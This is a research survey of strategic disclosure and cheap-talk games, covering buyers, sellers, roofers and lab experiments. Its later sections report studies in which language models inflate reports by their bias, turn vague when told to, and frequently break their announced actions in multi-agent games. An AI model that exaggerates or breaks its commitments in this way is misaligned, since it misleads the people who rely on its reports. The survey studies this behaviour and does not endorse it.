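Suppose a product has five independent test scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its quality is their average. The seller shows only the two highest, 0.9 and 0.8. The other three could each be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, so the buyer should expect them to average 0.4 and estimate the quality at (0.9 + 0.8 + 3 × 0.4)/5 = 0.58. Treating the two shown scores as typical would give 0.85, and assuming the other three were 0 would give 0.34. If the seller had picked the same two scores out of twenty, the correct estimate would be about 0.45. The same scores are weaker evidence when the seller had more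 to choose from, so the buyer needs some idea of how many there were.

Jiang examines a case in which the receiver doesn't know this number. New hedge funds trade with their own money before they take outside investors. A manager can then hide bad early weeks by pretending the record began after them, but can't remove weeks from the middle. Investors can't rule out earlier losses, however long a record the manager shows.

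A longer record is more credible. If a fund rose, fell and rose again over three weeks, its manager could show all three weeks or only the last, and gains would exceed losses by one either way. Jiang proves that the manager shows at least those three weeks, because a fund with a one-week history could not show three. Some managers also reveal early losses they could have left out. If every fund with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of a missing record that a fund with only slightly more losses than gains would do better to show everything.

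### Costs, unknown motives and fixed prices

Proof can also cost money. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, lists disclosure costs among the reasons that unraveling may fail and credits the point to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). Suppose every seller has evidence, quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and showing the proof costs c. A seller shows it only if ω exceeds the value of silence by more than c. If t is the quality at which the seller is indifferent, silent sellers' cars average t/2, and

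t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

Buyers then value a silent seller's car at c, the cost of proof. At a cost of 0.1, sellers of the worst fifth of cars offer no proof, and buyers value those cars at 0.1. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no seller pays it and silence carries no information. The absence of an expensive certificate is therefore weak evidence against a product, especially where products differ little in quality.

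A receiver who doesn't know what the sender wants can't tell which grade is the worst case. In the five-grade example, suppose a surveyor holds the report. Half of surveyors work for sellers and want a high estimate, half work for rival dealers and want a low one, and the buyer can't tell them apart. If the buyer reads silence as a 3, the sellers' surveyors hide 1s and 2s and the rivals' surveyors hide 4s and 5s. The hidden grades average 3, so the buyer's reading is correct on average and the unraveling never starts. Two reports in five stay hidden. If the buyer knew who employed the surveyor, it could read silence as a 1 from a seller's surveyor and a 5 from a rival's, and it would learn every grade. Disclosing the surveyor's interest therefore restores communication here, although disclosing an adviser's interest can reduce communication in cheap talk.

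A fixed price can stop unraveling too, because the owner of an excellent car gains nothing by proving that it is more than good enough. Suppose every car costs 2.8 and the buyer can only accept or refuse. If no seller shows the report, the average car is worth 3, so the buyer buys and gains 0.2 on average. Even the owner of a car worth 5 makes the sale without the report, so universal silence is an equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium. If the buyer refuses any car without a report, the owners of 3s, 4s and 5s all show theirs, and the buyer gains 0.72 on average. Skepticism therefore earns the buyer more than three times as much as trust, even though silence would not indicate a bad car if the buyer trusted it.

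Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, work out how much a seller can gain by withholding what it could prove. In one example, quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The buyer buys the product with an add-on if its expected quality is at least 0.75, the product alone if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and nothing otherwise. The seller earns 1 on the bundle and 0.5 on the product alone, so it would earn 0.375 on average if it disclosed everything.

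In the seller's best equilibrium, it groups a few poor products with the excellent ones. It proves only that quality is either between 0.25 and about 0.31 or above about 0.69. Those products average exactly 0.75, so the buyer takes the bundle. The products in between average 0.5, so the buyer takes them alone. The seller's average earnings rise to 0.56. A product of quality 0.3 sells with the add-on and one of quality 0.6 sells without it, although the seller's statements are all true and the buyer interprets them correctly.

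### A seller who prefers not to know

So far chance has determined what evidence the seller has, but a seller can also choose what to find out. The car in the earlier example is good with probability 0.3 and priced at 50. After a thorough inspection with a provable result, the buyer would buy only good cars and gain 15 on average. The seller does better with a laxer inspection that passes every good car and three in seven bad ones. The buyer is still just willing to buy a car that passes, so the seller makes a sale 60% of the time instead of 30%, and the buyer's average gain falls to zero.

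In this example the seller reveals everything it knows. Escudé shows that this is typical when a sender secretly chooses what to learn. The sender deliberately avoids learning too much, but as long as it can prove some news that is better than the prior, the receiver learns everything the sender learned. Asking such a seller to disclose more would therefore achieve nothing.

Escudé also finds that the receiver does best under strict rules of proof, where only certainty that the state is good can be proved and anything weaker counts as mere talk. A pass from the lax inspection would then persuade nobody, so the seller would order the thorough one and the buyer would get its 15 back.

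### Receivers who miss the inference

The remaining condition is that the receiver understands what silence implies. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with people in a laboratory game much like the one with five grades. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or withheld it, and the receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, so in equilibrium a receiver who saw no report should have guessed 1.

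Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to guess, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers were not skeptical enough when a sender reported nothing. Their guesses were consistent with their stated beliefs, so mistaken beliefs explain at least part of their error.

A homeowner who believed the roofer more than equilibrium warranted could come out ahead, but receivers in this game can't justify excess trust that way. If they respond to silence by guessing a number g above 1, a sender gains by staying silent only when the true number is below g. The withheld numbers therefore average less than g, so the guess is too high by both the best-response and equilibrium standards.

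Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers had no repeated feedback. Feedback would help because a receiver who learns the withheld numbers can count them instead of reasoning about the sender. Suppose receivers begin by guessing 3, then find that the withheld numbers are 1s and 2s, averaging 1.5. When they lower their guess to 1.5, senders with a 2 start reporting it, and only the 1s stay hidden. In this idealised case, a second correction, to 1, is enough. A buyer who deals with a new seller each time and never finds out what the last one held back can't make these corrections.

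### When senders want opposite things

A buyer who never makes the inference may still learn the facts if somebody else wants to reveal them. Suppose a buyer always treats silence as a 3. With only the seller to rely on, this buyer pays 3 for cars worth 1 or 2 and overpays by 0.6 on average across all five grades. If a rival dealer has seen the same report and wants the price to be low, the seller reveals the 4s and 5s, the rival reveals the 1s and 2s, and the buyer is right about the 3s by default. The same works for any other starting number, because whenever it is wrong, either the seller or the rival gains by correcting it.

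*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examined how widely this result holds. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, full revelation requires that, whatever the facts are, at least one sender wants them known. Two salespeople who share the commission on the same car don't meet this condition, because both would hide a score of 1.

Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition alone generally doesn't protect an unsophisticated receiver, though it can if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed. A strategically sophisticated receiver who knows the senders' interests and the relevant variables may not need competition. In some other settings, the receiver needs both competing senders and its own skepticism. The rival dealer also has to possess the report and be able to show it cheaply, so the problems that Dye and others identified can apply to the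 rival too.

### Language models and missing evidence

No published experiment appears to have tested language models in the disclosure game itself. In this game, a sender with an interest in the outcome either shows proof or stays silent, and the model has to judge what silence means.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) come close to testing selected evidence in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. They divided transcripts of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey into pieces of evidence and had six language models play the court, facing a prosecution that wanted a conviction whatever the truth. The models received the evidence in three rounds, starting with the pieces either most or least favourable to conviction. Without instructions on how to update their beliefs, the models came fairly close to Bayes' rule, and the order of the evidence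 had a limited effect. In trials where the pieces were roughly independent, the models' stated beliefs correlated with approximate Bayesian posteriors, moderately for the larger models and less for the smaller ones.

All of the evidence reached the court by the third round, so the models never had to judge what the prosecution might be withholding permanently. Their results show how well they weigh evidence they can see. A version of Dye's game would test how well they interpret silence. With q at 0.25 and quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that assumes the worst would value silence at 0, one that overlooks the sender's motives would value it at 0.5, and the correct value is 1/3.

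*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gives a reason to expect language models to trust too much. Models checked whether documents were still current, using a record that could be incomplete. They caught fewer errors when the record included a truthful line saying that it listed no replacement for the document. A little reassurance would be justified if the record rarely missed a replacement. But nobody in the experiment stood to gain from a missing entry, so it can't show whether models would become more suspicious if somebody did.

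## Senders who are sometimes honest

Some car sellers won't lie to a customer, even to make a sale. Let h be the share of sellers who always tell the truth, and suppose the rest call every car good. Then q, the share of bad-car owners who make the claim, is 1 − h, and the probability that a car called good really is good becomes

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − h))

The buyer needs a probability of at least 0.5 that the car is good, so the share of honest sellers, h, has to be at least 4/7, or about 57%. If half of sellers are honest, the probability is only 0.46 and the buyer should still decline. The threshold for h is lower when good cars are more common. It is 89% where one car in ten is good, and a third where four in ten are.

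Honest sellers also change the equilibrium. With h at 0.8, every seller willing to lie already does, so a trusting buyer gives nobody a new reason to lie. Buying on the claim is then both a best response and part of an equilibrium. An experimenter who left honest sellers out of the calculation would conclude that the buyer should ignore the claim, and wrongly call this buyer credulous.

The right discount depends on why senders are honest as well as on how many of them are.

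### When lying costs something

Fines for false statements, the effort of faking evidence and a plain dislike of lying can all make a lie costly. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's game of the biased adviser. In the roofer's case, let m be the share of the roof that the roofer says needs replacing. The roofer now also loses k times the square of the lie:

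roofer's loss = (a − ω − b)² + k(m − ω)²

At b = 0.25, a roofer who can lie without penalty is no use to the homeowner. When k is also 0.25, in the equilibria Kartik focuses on, a roofer who finds that 10% of the roof needs replacing says 48%, and one who finds 20% says 71%. The homeowner knows this pattern, so replaces 10% and 20% respectively. Once the true share passes about 28%, every roofer says the whole roof needs replacing. The homeowner can't tell these roofs apart and replaces 64% of each.

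The homeowner loses 0.032 on average this way, compared with 0.083 from ignoring the roofer and 0.177 from taking the roofer's claims literally. So the homeowner should discount these claims very heavily, but ignoring them would more than double the average loss.

Even an honest roofer has to exaggerate, because the homeowner would take a truthful "20%" for an inflated 2%. Exaggeration stops only at the top of the scale, where roofers have no higher figure to claim. In the 2007 model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, the scale has no top, so a rational receiver can recover the truth exactly.

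Kartik shows that the roofer's claims remain informative as long as b is below k + 1/4, so at k = 0.25 even a roofer with a bias of 0.4 makes informative claims. As k grows, the claims approach the truth and the game resembles one with verifiable messages more closely. Nearly all roofers claim the maximum as k approaches zero. Kartik gives the example of a stock analyst whose firm also underwrites the stock. A high rating helps the firm's business, but the analyst's pay and future reputation depend partly on accuracy.

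### When some receivers believe everything

A sender gains more from exaggerating if some listeners take the message literally. Ottaviani and Squintani modelled such listeners in 2006. Kartik shows that they affect the sender much as a cost of lying would, because a naive homeowner who hears "replace everything" will do so, and on a fairly sound roof that is more than the roofer wants. If a share n of listeners is naive, the equivalent k is n/(1 − n).

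Suppose one homeowner in five is naive, so that k is 0.25, and b is still 0.25. The roofer would like a naive homeowner to replace 25 percentage points more than necessary, so he now claims 25% even for a perfect roof. If he finds that 10% needs replacing, he claims 73%. Strategic homeowners correctly infer 10%, while naive ones replace 73% of the roof. He makes the maximum claim for every roof that needs more than about 16% replaced, so strategic homeowners learn less than they did from a roofer who disliked lying to the same degree. They lose 0.050 on average, which is still less than they would lose by ignoring the roofer.

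Naive buyers don't make the car seller's praise any more informative. The seller wants the sale whatever the car is like, so he has no reason to tone down the praise even if buyers believe all of it. Naive receivers give a sender a reason to hold back only if the sender's bias is limited.

Chen (2011) allows for both honest senders and naive receivers, and claims are again inflated. The receiver has a harder problem, because "48%" may come from an honest roofer describing a 48% roof or from an exaggerator describing a much sounder one. The best response averages over the two possibilities, so it will be too low for the honest roofer and too high for the exaggerator.

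### When honesty is an investment

A sender with no scruples may still tell the truth for a while to be believed later. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), senders earn trust by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information, and they may eventually benefit from exploiting that trust.

Suppose 40% of car dealers never lie and 60% care only about sales. A buyer deals with the same dealer twice and finds out after each deal whether the dealer told the truth. The first deal is for one car on the usual terms, and the second is for three identical cars, which triples every amount.

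In the second deal, a selfish dealer will call the cars good whether or not they are, because it has no later business to protect. The buyer should therefore buy only if it thinks the dealer is at least 57% likely to be honest, and at the outset that probability is only 40%.

In the first deal, a selfish dealer with a bad car can lie or admit that the car is bad. Lying earns this sale, but the buyer finds out and refuses the second deal. Admitting it loses this sale but gives the dealer a chance at the larger second one. If every selfish dealer admitted it, the buyer would learn nothing about the dealer from the admission. The buyer's estimate would stay at 40%, there would be no second sale, and the dealers would have given up the first for nothing. If every selfish dealer lied, an admission would convince the buyer that the dealer was honest, so any selfish dealer could win the larger sale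 by making one.

In equilibrium, half of the selfish dealers lie. The dealers who admit to a bad car are then the honest 40% and the other half of the selfish dealers, who make up 30%, so the chance that such a dealer is honest is 4/7, which is the buyer's threshold. After an admission, the buyer agrees to the second deal a third of the time. A selfish dealer who waits therefore earns ⅓ × 3 = 1 on average, the same as by lying at once.

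The prospect of a second deal makes the first one safer for the buyer. Only 30% of dealers would lie about a bad car in the first deal, so a car the dealer calls good is good with probability 0.59. The buyer accepts and gains 4.5 on average, although it should refuse if there is only one deal. In the larger second deal, the buyer gains nothing on average.

A dealer who truthfully praises a good car earns no trust in this example, because every dealer with a good car would do the same. The buyer's estimate of the dealer's honesty rises only after the dealer admits something that loses a sale. A long record of accurate statements is therefore weak evidence of honesty if all of them suited the sender.

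In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) tested whether people anticipate a betrayal. In each of 20 rounds, a sender saw whether a number was 0 or 1 and sent a message about it. The receiver chose a point between 0 and 1, earned more the closer that choice was to the number, and then learned the number. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's choice was from the number.

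In equilibrium, about 15% of the human senders would tell the truth four times and then lie in the fifth round. The share can't be much higher because receivers would stop trusting senders who had been honest so far, which is also why selfish dealers can't all wait. In the experiment, about 27% did this, and they profited because receivers trusted them too much in the fifth round. Receivers earned less against them than against other human senders.

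Ettinger and Jehiel think that many receivers reasoned too coarsely. Receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall, and may have assumed that they were equally likely to lie in every round. If so, a human would rarely send four true messages in a row, and the chance of a lie in the key fifth round after four true messages would be only 10%. But humans who told the truth four times and then lied made up about 22% of all senders, slightly more than the computers. When the game ended straight after the key round, only 5% of senders used this tactic, and Ettinger and Jehiel's theory doesn't explain the drop.

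### How people treat a biased adviser

Experiments in which sender and receiver meet only once remove reputation as a reason for honesty but leave the other reasons. The best known is Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. The numbers below are from the 2003 working paper, whose final version appeared in 2006.

The sender saw a number, equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver wanted to match the true number, and the sender wanted the receiver to choose that number plus d. Both knew d. The players, mostly undergraduates at UCLA, switched roles at random and never met the same partner twice.

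| Sender's bias (d) | Correlation of message with truth: equilibrium / actual | Correlation of choice with message: equilibrium / actual | Receiver's average points: equilibrium / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 110.0 / 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 87.4 / 83.7 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 71.6 / 65.8 |

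The equilibrium figures are for the most informative equilibrium. As theory predicts, receivers learned less from messages as the bias grew. But at every bias above 0.5, senders revealed more and receivers relied on the messages more than equilibrium allows. A survey of the field in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* finds the same pattern over 25 years of experiments. Senders tend to add something to the true number instead of dividing the possibilities into cells as Crawford and Sobel's advisers do. Receivers can therefore infer more than theory predicts.

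At d = 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, and the receiver should choose 5 whatever the message. Here is what the messages were actually worth:

| Message | Average true number | Best response | Receivers' average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 4.1 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.6 |

More than half of all messages were 9s, and even those carried some information. Receivers were right to listen to the messages but didn't discount them enough, so their average choice was above the best response for every message.

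Cai and Wang also calculated what receivers would have earned against these senders under different rules. Believing every message would have earned 58.2 points on average, ignoring every message 71.6, and responding optimally 76.6. Receivers as a group earned 65.8, so their trust left them worse off than if they had ignored every message.

### Reasoning a few steps ahead

One explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead. In a level-k model, each player assumes that the others reason one step less than they do, and responds to that. Crawford first applied the idea to communication in 2003. Cai and Wang start from a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes it, then build up the steps for d = 4:

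- A level-0 sender reports the true number, and a level-0 receiver believes it.
- A level-1 sender expects to be believed and adds 4, up to the maximum of 9. A level-1 receiver undoes this, choosing 1 on hearing 5 and 3 on hearing 7.
- A level-2 sender expects this correction and always says 9. A level-2 receiver expects nothing but 9s and always chooses 5.

The true number was lower on average when senders said 5 than when they said 3, because many of those who said 5 had seen a 1 and added 4.

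In a session of 31 rounds at d = 4, Cai and Wang could classify 24 of the 32 players by how they behaved as senders. Two told the truth, eight added the bias, ten always said 9, and four responded optimally to how receivers behaved. As receivers, three believed the messages, three subtracted the bias, eleven ignored the messages, nine responded optimally, and six fitted no type. A mixture like this produces more communication than equilibrium does, although very few players are simply honest.

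The classification is rough. The higher types behave so similarly in this game that several players fitted two or three of them equally well. The model matched the data closely only when Cai and Wang assumed that the unclassified players acted at random half the time.

### Is the extra trust a mistake?

The remaining dispute is about why senders tell the truth. Gneezy found in 2005 that people avoid some profitable lies even when they would accept the same outcome without lying, which suggests that they dislike lying itself. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) compares this explanation with limited reasoning. Players in teams of two had to exchange opinions with their teammates on how to play, which revealed what they expected of their opponents. Each player also reported private information to the experimenters, a task in which no other player could be misled.

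Most truthful messages were the sender's best response to what the sender expected the receiver to do, though those expectations seldom matched equilibrium. Honesty towards the experimenters only weakly predicted honesty towards an opponent. Players behaved much the same when they knew a round wouldn't count towards the opponent's pay, so concern for the opponent seems to explain little.

If Lafky and colleagues are right, the honest senders represented by h aren't a fixed group. A sender who tells the truth because of what they expect the receiver to do may lie when that expectation changes. Lafky and colleagues also describe a 2009 experiment by Sutter in which many senders told the truth because they expected the receiver to disbelieve it. A receiver who automatically distrusts an opponent can therefore be misled by a true statement.

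How often senders are honest matters more to the receiver than why they are honest. In equilibrium, receivers at d = 4 should not trust messages at all. Given how senders actually behaved, some trust was the best response, but Cai and Wang's receivers trusted more than that. The loss from trusting too much depended on the payoffs. In another session, where large errors lost fewer points, receivers at d = 4 earned 80.5 points, compared with 79.7 for ignoring the messages. At biases of 1.2 and 2, receivers in that session also trusted more than equilibrium predicts, and earned between 3 and 4 points more than the equilibrium payoff.

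Some receivers trust too little. The eleven who ignored messages in Cai and Wang's long session played the equilibrium strategy exactly or nearly so, and earned about 5 points a round less than they would have with the best response. Lore and Heydari cite a 2016 study by Li and Peeters as evidence of the same overcaution. An average over all receivers can hide both excessive trust and excessive suspicion, since their effects partly cancel out.

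Experience doesn't reliably correct either mistake. Cai and Wang found no clear change over 31 rounds against new partners. They contrast this with a 2001 experiment by Blume and colleagues, where players met the same partners repeatedly and saw a summary of how others had played. Those senders came to reveal less, and the receivers became less gullible. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private interests addressed the same receiver, and their exaggeration grew until communication broke down. In *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016), the same people played closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three possible states than in one with five. A discount estimated from one group of senders may therefore be wrong for the same people in a different game.

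## Language models as biased advisers

People playing the roofer's part tend to reveal more than they would in equilibrium, but language models may behave differently. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models in that role.

Each prompt contained the true state ω, the bias b, both sides' payoff formulas and an instruction to write one short message to the receiver. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. One prompt version was neutral, one instructed the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressed accurate and honest communication. Two more specified how many cells to use, one correctly and one wrongly. The models answered 39,569 prompts in all.

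In place of an actual receiver, a statistical procedure called the decoder computed what a receiver who knew each model's habits would infer from its messages. The researchers then scored how much that inference revealed about ω, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The score divides the range of ω into 20 equal bins, and identifying one bin takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. A choice between two messages conveys at most one bit, so a sender who uses only two, such as "a little" and "a lot", can score no more than 0.23. In the two-cell equilibrium at b = 0.12, the score is 0.18.

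At that bias the eight models scored 0.82. Across the four positive biases, their messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the finest partition. The study began with four of the models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B), and their results show how they did it:

| Bias b | Informativeness in equilibrium | Informativeness measured | Line fitted to the models' reports |
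|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | ω |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.007 + 0.999ω |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.035 + 0.994ω |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.077 + 0.968ω |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.130 + 0.904ω |

The models report the truth plus their bias. At b = 0.12, a model that sees a roof that needs 20% replaced reports about 31%. The slope falls a little as the bias grows, partly because reports cannot exceed 1. A sender who always added 0.12, up to that limit, would show a slope of 0.96.

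Not every model understood the game. When asked which action each side would like best, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 15 questions correctly, while Llama-3.3-70B got only one right. Llama may therefore have just been repeating the number it saw.

Telling the models to maximise their payoff, rather than to be honest, barely changed how informative their messages were. Informativeness was 0.037 higher under one method of decoding the messages and 0.022 lower under another. However, a report of ω + 0.12 is exactly as informative as a report of ω to a receiver who knows that the sender always adds 0.12, so the honesty prompt could have reduced the exaggeration without changing the score.

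### Telling the models how vague to be

Perhaps the models revealed so much because they couldn't work out the equilibrium, so one version of the prompt told them how many cells the finest partition has, but not where the cuts fall. Four newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could often work out the cuts themselves. Depending on the bias, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct cell in 84% to 99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 27% to 64% and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 45%. The four older models almost never did so.

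In the control version, the prompt asked for two more cells than any equilibrium permits. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 then stated a cell of the true partition in at most 2% of messages, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 9% to 35%, so the models weren't falling back on a partition they had already learned.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the newer models can be strategically vague but aren't unless asked. This may slightly overstate the models' ability. The prompt supplied the number of cells, which a sender would otherwise have to derive by reasoning about the receiver's suspicion, so the models only had to do the arithmetic. The result doesn't show that they would work out unaided that exact reports can't last in equilibrium.

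Vagueness is not obviously the better choice either. The roofer would do better by committing to exact reports than by using the two-cell partition, but has no way to commit. A language model whose reporting habit is steady and widely known has come close to making that commitment.

### Two measuring errors

The study could easily have reached the opposite conclusion if it had relied on its embedding-based decoder. This decoder turned each message into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent what a text is about. Almost all the messages were bare figures such as "0.0592", and embeddings of this kind don't preserve the size of a number written in digits. With this decoder, the first four models scored 0.30 on average over the positive biases. The equilibrium average is 0.32, so the models would have appeared to behave much as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts.

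The embedding-based decoder failed a check at b = 0. With no conflict of interest, the models just state ω, so a working decoder should recover it almost perfectly, but the embeddings accounted for only 53% of its variation. The researchers switched to a decoder that reads the number in a message when there is one, and it recovered 99%.

They also found a fault in their method for counting cells. It added a penalty of 5.3 for each extra cell, but extra cells could reduce the error by only about 17 in total. The method could therefore never count more than two cells, even for a sender who used exactly seven. In the first run it counted two at b = 0, where the models were revealing everything. The corrected version scales the error by a separate estimate of the noise in the data, and it finds the right number of cells for an artificial sender.

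### Four ways to read the same report

Suppose a homeowner must decide how to act on a report from one of these models, and the model states exactly ω + b. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested no receivers, so the losses below are this report's own calculations from the homeowner's payoff formula.

| Bias b | Subtract the bias | Take the number literally | Follow the equilibrium partition | Ignore the message |
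|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.083 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.29 | 0 | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Literal trust loses b² and ignoring the message loses 1/12, so literal trust is better until b reaches √(1/12), or about 0.29. This holds even between 0.25 and 0.29, where the only equilibrium is babbling. The experiment only tested biases up to 0.12, so the lower rows assume that the habit continues at larger biases.

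These figures change slightly if reports can't exceed 1. At b = 0.12, subtracting the bias then gives a loss of 0.0006, and literal trust gives a loss of 0.013. The bias at which literal trust does no better than ignoring the report rises to about 0.33.

The scatter of real messages around the line matters more. In the first run, a receiver calibrated on each model's other messages would still have lost 0.010 at b = 0.12. A receiver who took the messages literally would have lost roughly 0.02, an estimate based on the fitted line and the scatter. Both losses are still smaller than the loss under the partition.

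The partition's loss is as low as 0.035 only if the homeowner knows which reports count as "a lot". A roof at the cut point of 0.26 produces a report of 0.38, so the right threshold for reports is 0.38. If the homeowner uses 0.26, too many sound roofs end up in the upper cell and the loss rises to 0.057.

### Which benchmark should a researcher use?

If 30% of a roof needs replacing and b = 0.12, the model reports 42%. A receiver who subtracts the bias replaces 30%, one who takes the report literally replaces 42%, and one who ignores it replaces 50%. The equilibrium response is 63%, because a true share of 0.30 falls in the upper cell. The supposedly sophisticated equilibrium receiver therefore replaces more than twice as much of the roof as necessary, and more than the receiver who takes the report literally.

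A researcher who used equilibrium as the benchmark would give full marks to the homeowner who answers 63% and mark the one who answers 30% as wrong by 33 points, although 30% is exactly right. Using best response as the benchmark would reverse those scores, and the literal reader would count as mildly credulous, with an answer 12 points too high.

The best-response benchmark is the right one for judging whether a receiver handled these particular senders well, but calculating it requires a record of what those senders do. The equilibrium benchmark is more useful when nobody has observed the sender or the sender is likely to adapt, but it can describe both parties poorly, as it does here.

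A receiver tested on artificial messages has no natural best response until the experimenter specifies how the messages were generated. If the experimenter wrote them to match the equilibrium partition, the right answer is 63%.

### If the sender finds out

A homeowner who subtracts 0.12 gets the roof exactly right only while the model keeps adding 0.12. Once the model learns of the correction, it can report ω + 0.24 and get the action it prefers. In the level-k scheme that Cai and Wang used, the language models behave like level-1 senders, and adjusting for the correction in this way would be the next level up.

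If the sender's bias really is 0.12, one such step does limited damage. The homeowner ends up at ω + 0.12 and loses 0.014, as a literal reader did before. A sender facing a fixed correction would have no reason to add more, because that would push the homeowner past the sender's own ideal.

The reports become less informative as both sides keep adjusting. If the homeowner starts subtracting 0.24, the sender adds 0.36, and every roof with more than 64% to replace gets the same report of 1. Each further adjustment gives more roofs a report of 1, and no correction can tell them apart.

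Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, study this race with a much simpler sender than a language model. Their algorithm keeps a table of how well each message has done in each state, favours the messages that have done best, and occasionally tries others at random. The receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and responds optimally. When the two sides want the same thing, the algorithm learns to communicate even if it starts by babbling, and it achieves at least 98% of the possible benefit in their main example.

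When the sender is biased, the process provably never settles, even on one of Crawford and Sobel's partitions. In the simulations, the sender typically lumps together all states above some threshold. Below it, the messages reveal the state almost exactly, but their meaning keeps shifting as the sender in each state switches to the message used for the state above. Sender and receiver both earn more than they would in the best equilibrium.

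A simplified version of the roofer's game shows why this can happen. Suppose the homeowner can read every roof below the threshold exactly and knows only that the others lie above it. With b = 0.12, the threshold is 0.52. For a roof at the threshold, the roofer wants a response of 0.64. That is 0.12 from both 0.52, the response when the homeowner reads the roof exactly, and 0.76, the response when the homeowner knows only that the roof lies above the threshold. The homeowner loses about 0.009, a quarter of the equilibrium loss.

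That result depends on the receiver keeping up with every change. A buyer's agent that learned last spring how to correct for a sender's bias is in a worse position. People may not keep up either. In Minozzi and Woon's experiment, senders exaggerated less than was optimal and responded too little to their opponents' earlier behavior.

The experiment doesn't show how quickly a language model would adapt, because its models never saw how anyone responded. A model's habits may well last until its developer retrains it. But the company that deploys a sales agent can see buyers discounting its reports and add a line to its instructions, and one added line about cells was enough to change what the reasoning models sent. The advice to subtract b will therefore eventually stop working, and the receiver doesn't know when.

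### Senders that add something else

Some models do not add a constant, even without adaptation. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had older language models repeat a 2011 experiment by Özer and colleagues. In the experiment, a manufacturer privately sees a demand forecast and sends a message about it to a supplier, who decides how much capacity to build. Both the human manufacturers and the models sent higher messages when their forecasts were higher, although standard theory predicts that the message will be unrelated to the forecast.

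For each extra unit in the forecast, the message rose by 0.99 units with Qwen-32B, 0.96 with LLaMA-70B, 0.56 with GPT-4o mini and 0.39 with GPT-4. A receiver could correct the first two models' messages tolerably well by subtracting a constant. With GPT-4, the receiver would have to treat a one-unit difference between two messages as a difference of up to two and a half units between the forecasts, depending on how much the messages scatter.

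### The same model in six games

So a receiver needs to know which model it is dealing with, but even that isn't enough, according to *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In the study, groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent privately planned its action, announced an action to the others, heard their announcements and then acted. The announcements were cheap talk about what the agent would do, whereas the roofer's messages concern a fact.

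When all five agents ran on the same model, they broke their announcements this often:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a restaurant bill equally, ordering a cheap or an expensive dish | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fish in a lake that collapses if the group catches too much | 74% | 54% | 10% |
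| Volunteer, or hope that somebody else does | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Contribute to a shared pool | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Choose an effort level when the lowest effort sets the reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Shi and colleagues describe a single model as ranging from perfect honesty to near-total deviation. No model spans that range in the table's averages, but Claude Opus 4.6 does when only the first round is counted, keeping every announcement in the effort game and breaking every one in the restaurant and shared-pool games.

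Incentives account for some of this. In the effort game, all five agents do best if they announce full effort and deliver it, so they lose nothing by announcing honestly. In the restaurant game, each agent always does better by ordering the expensive dish, and gains if the others order cheaply.

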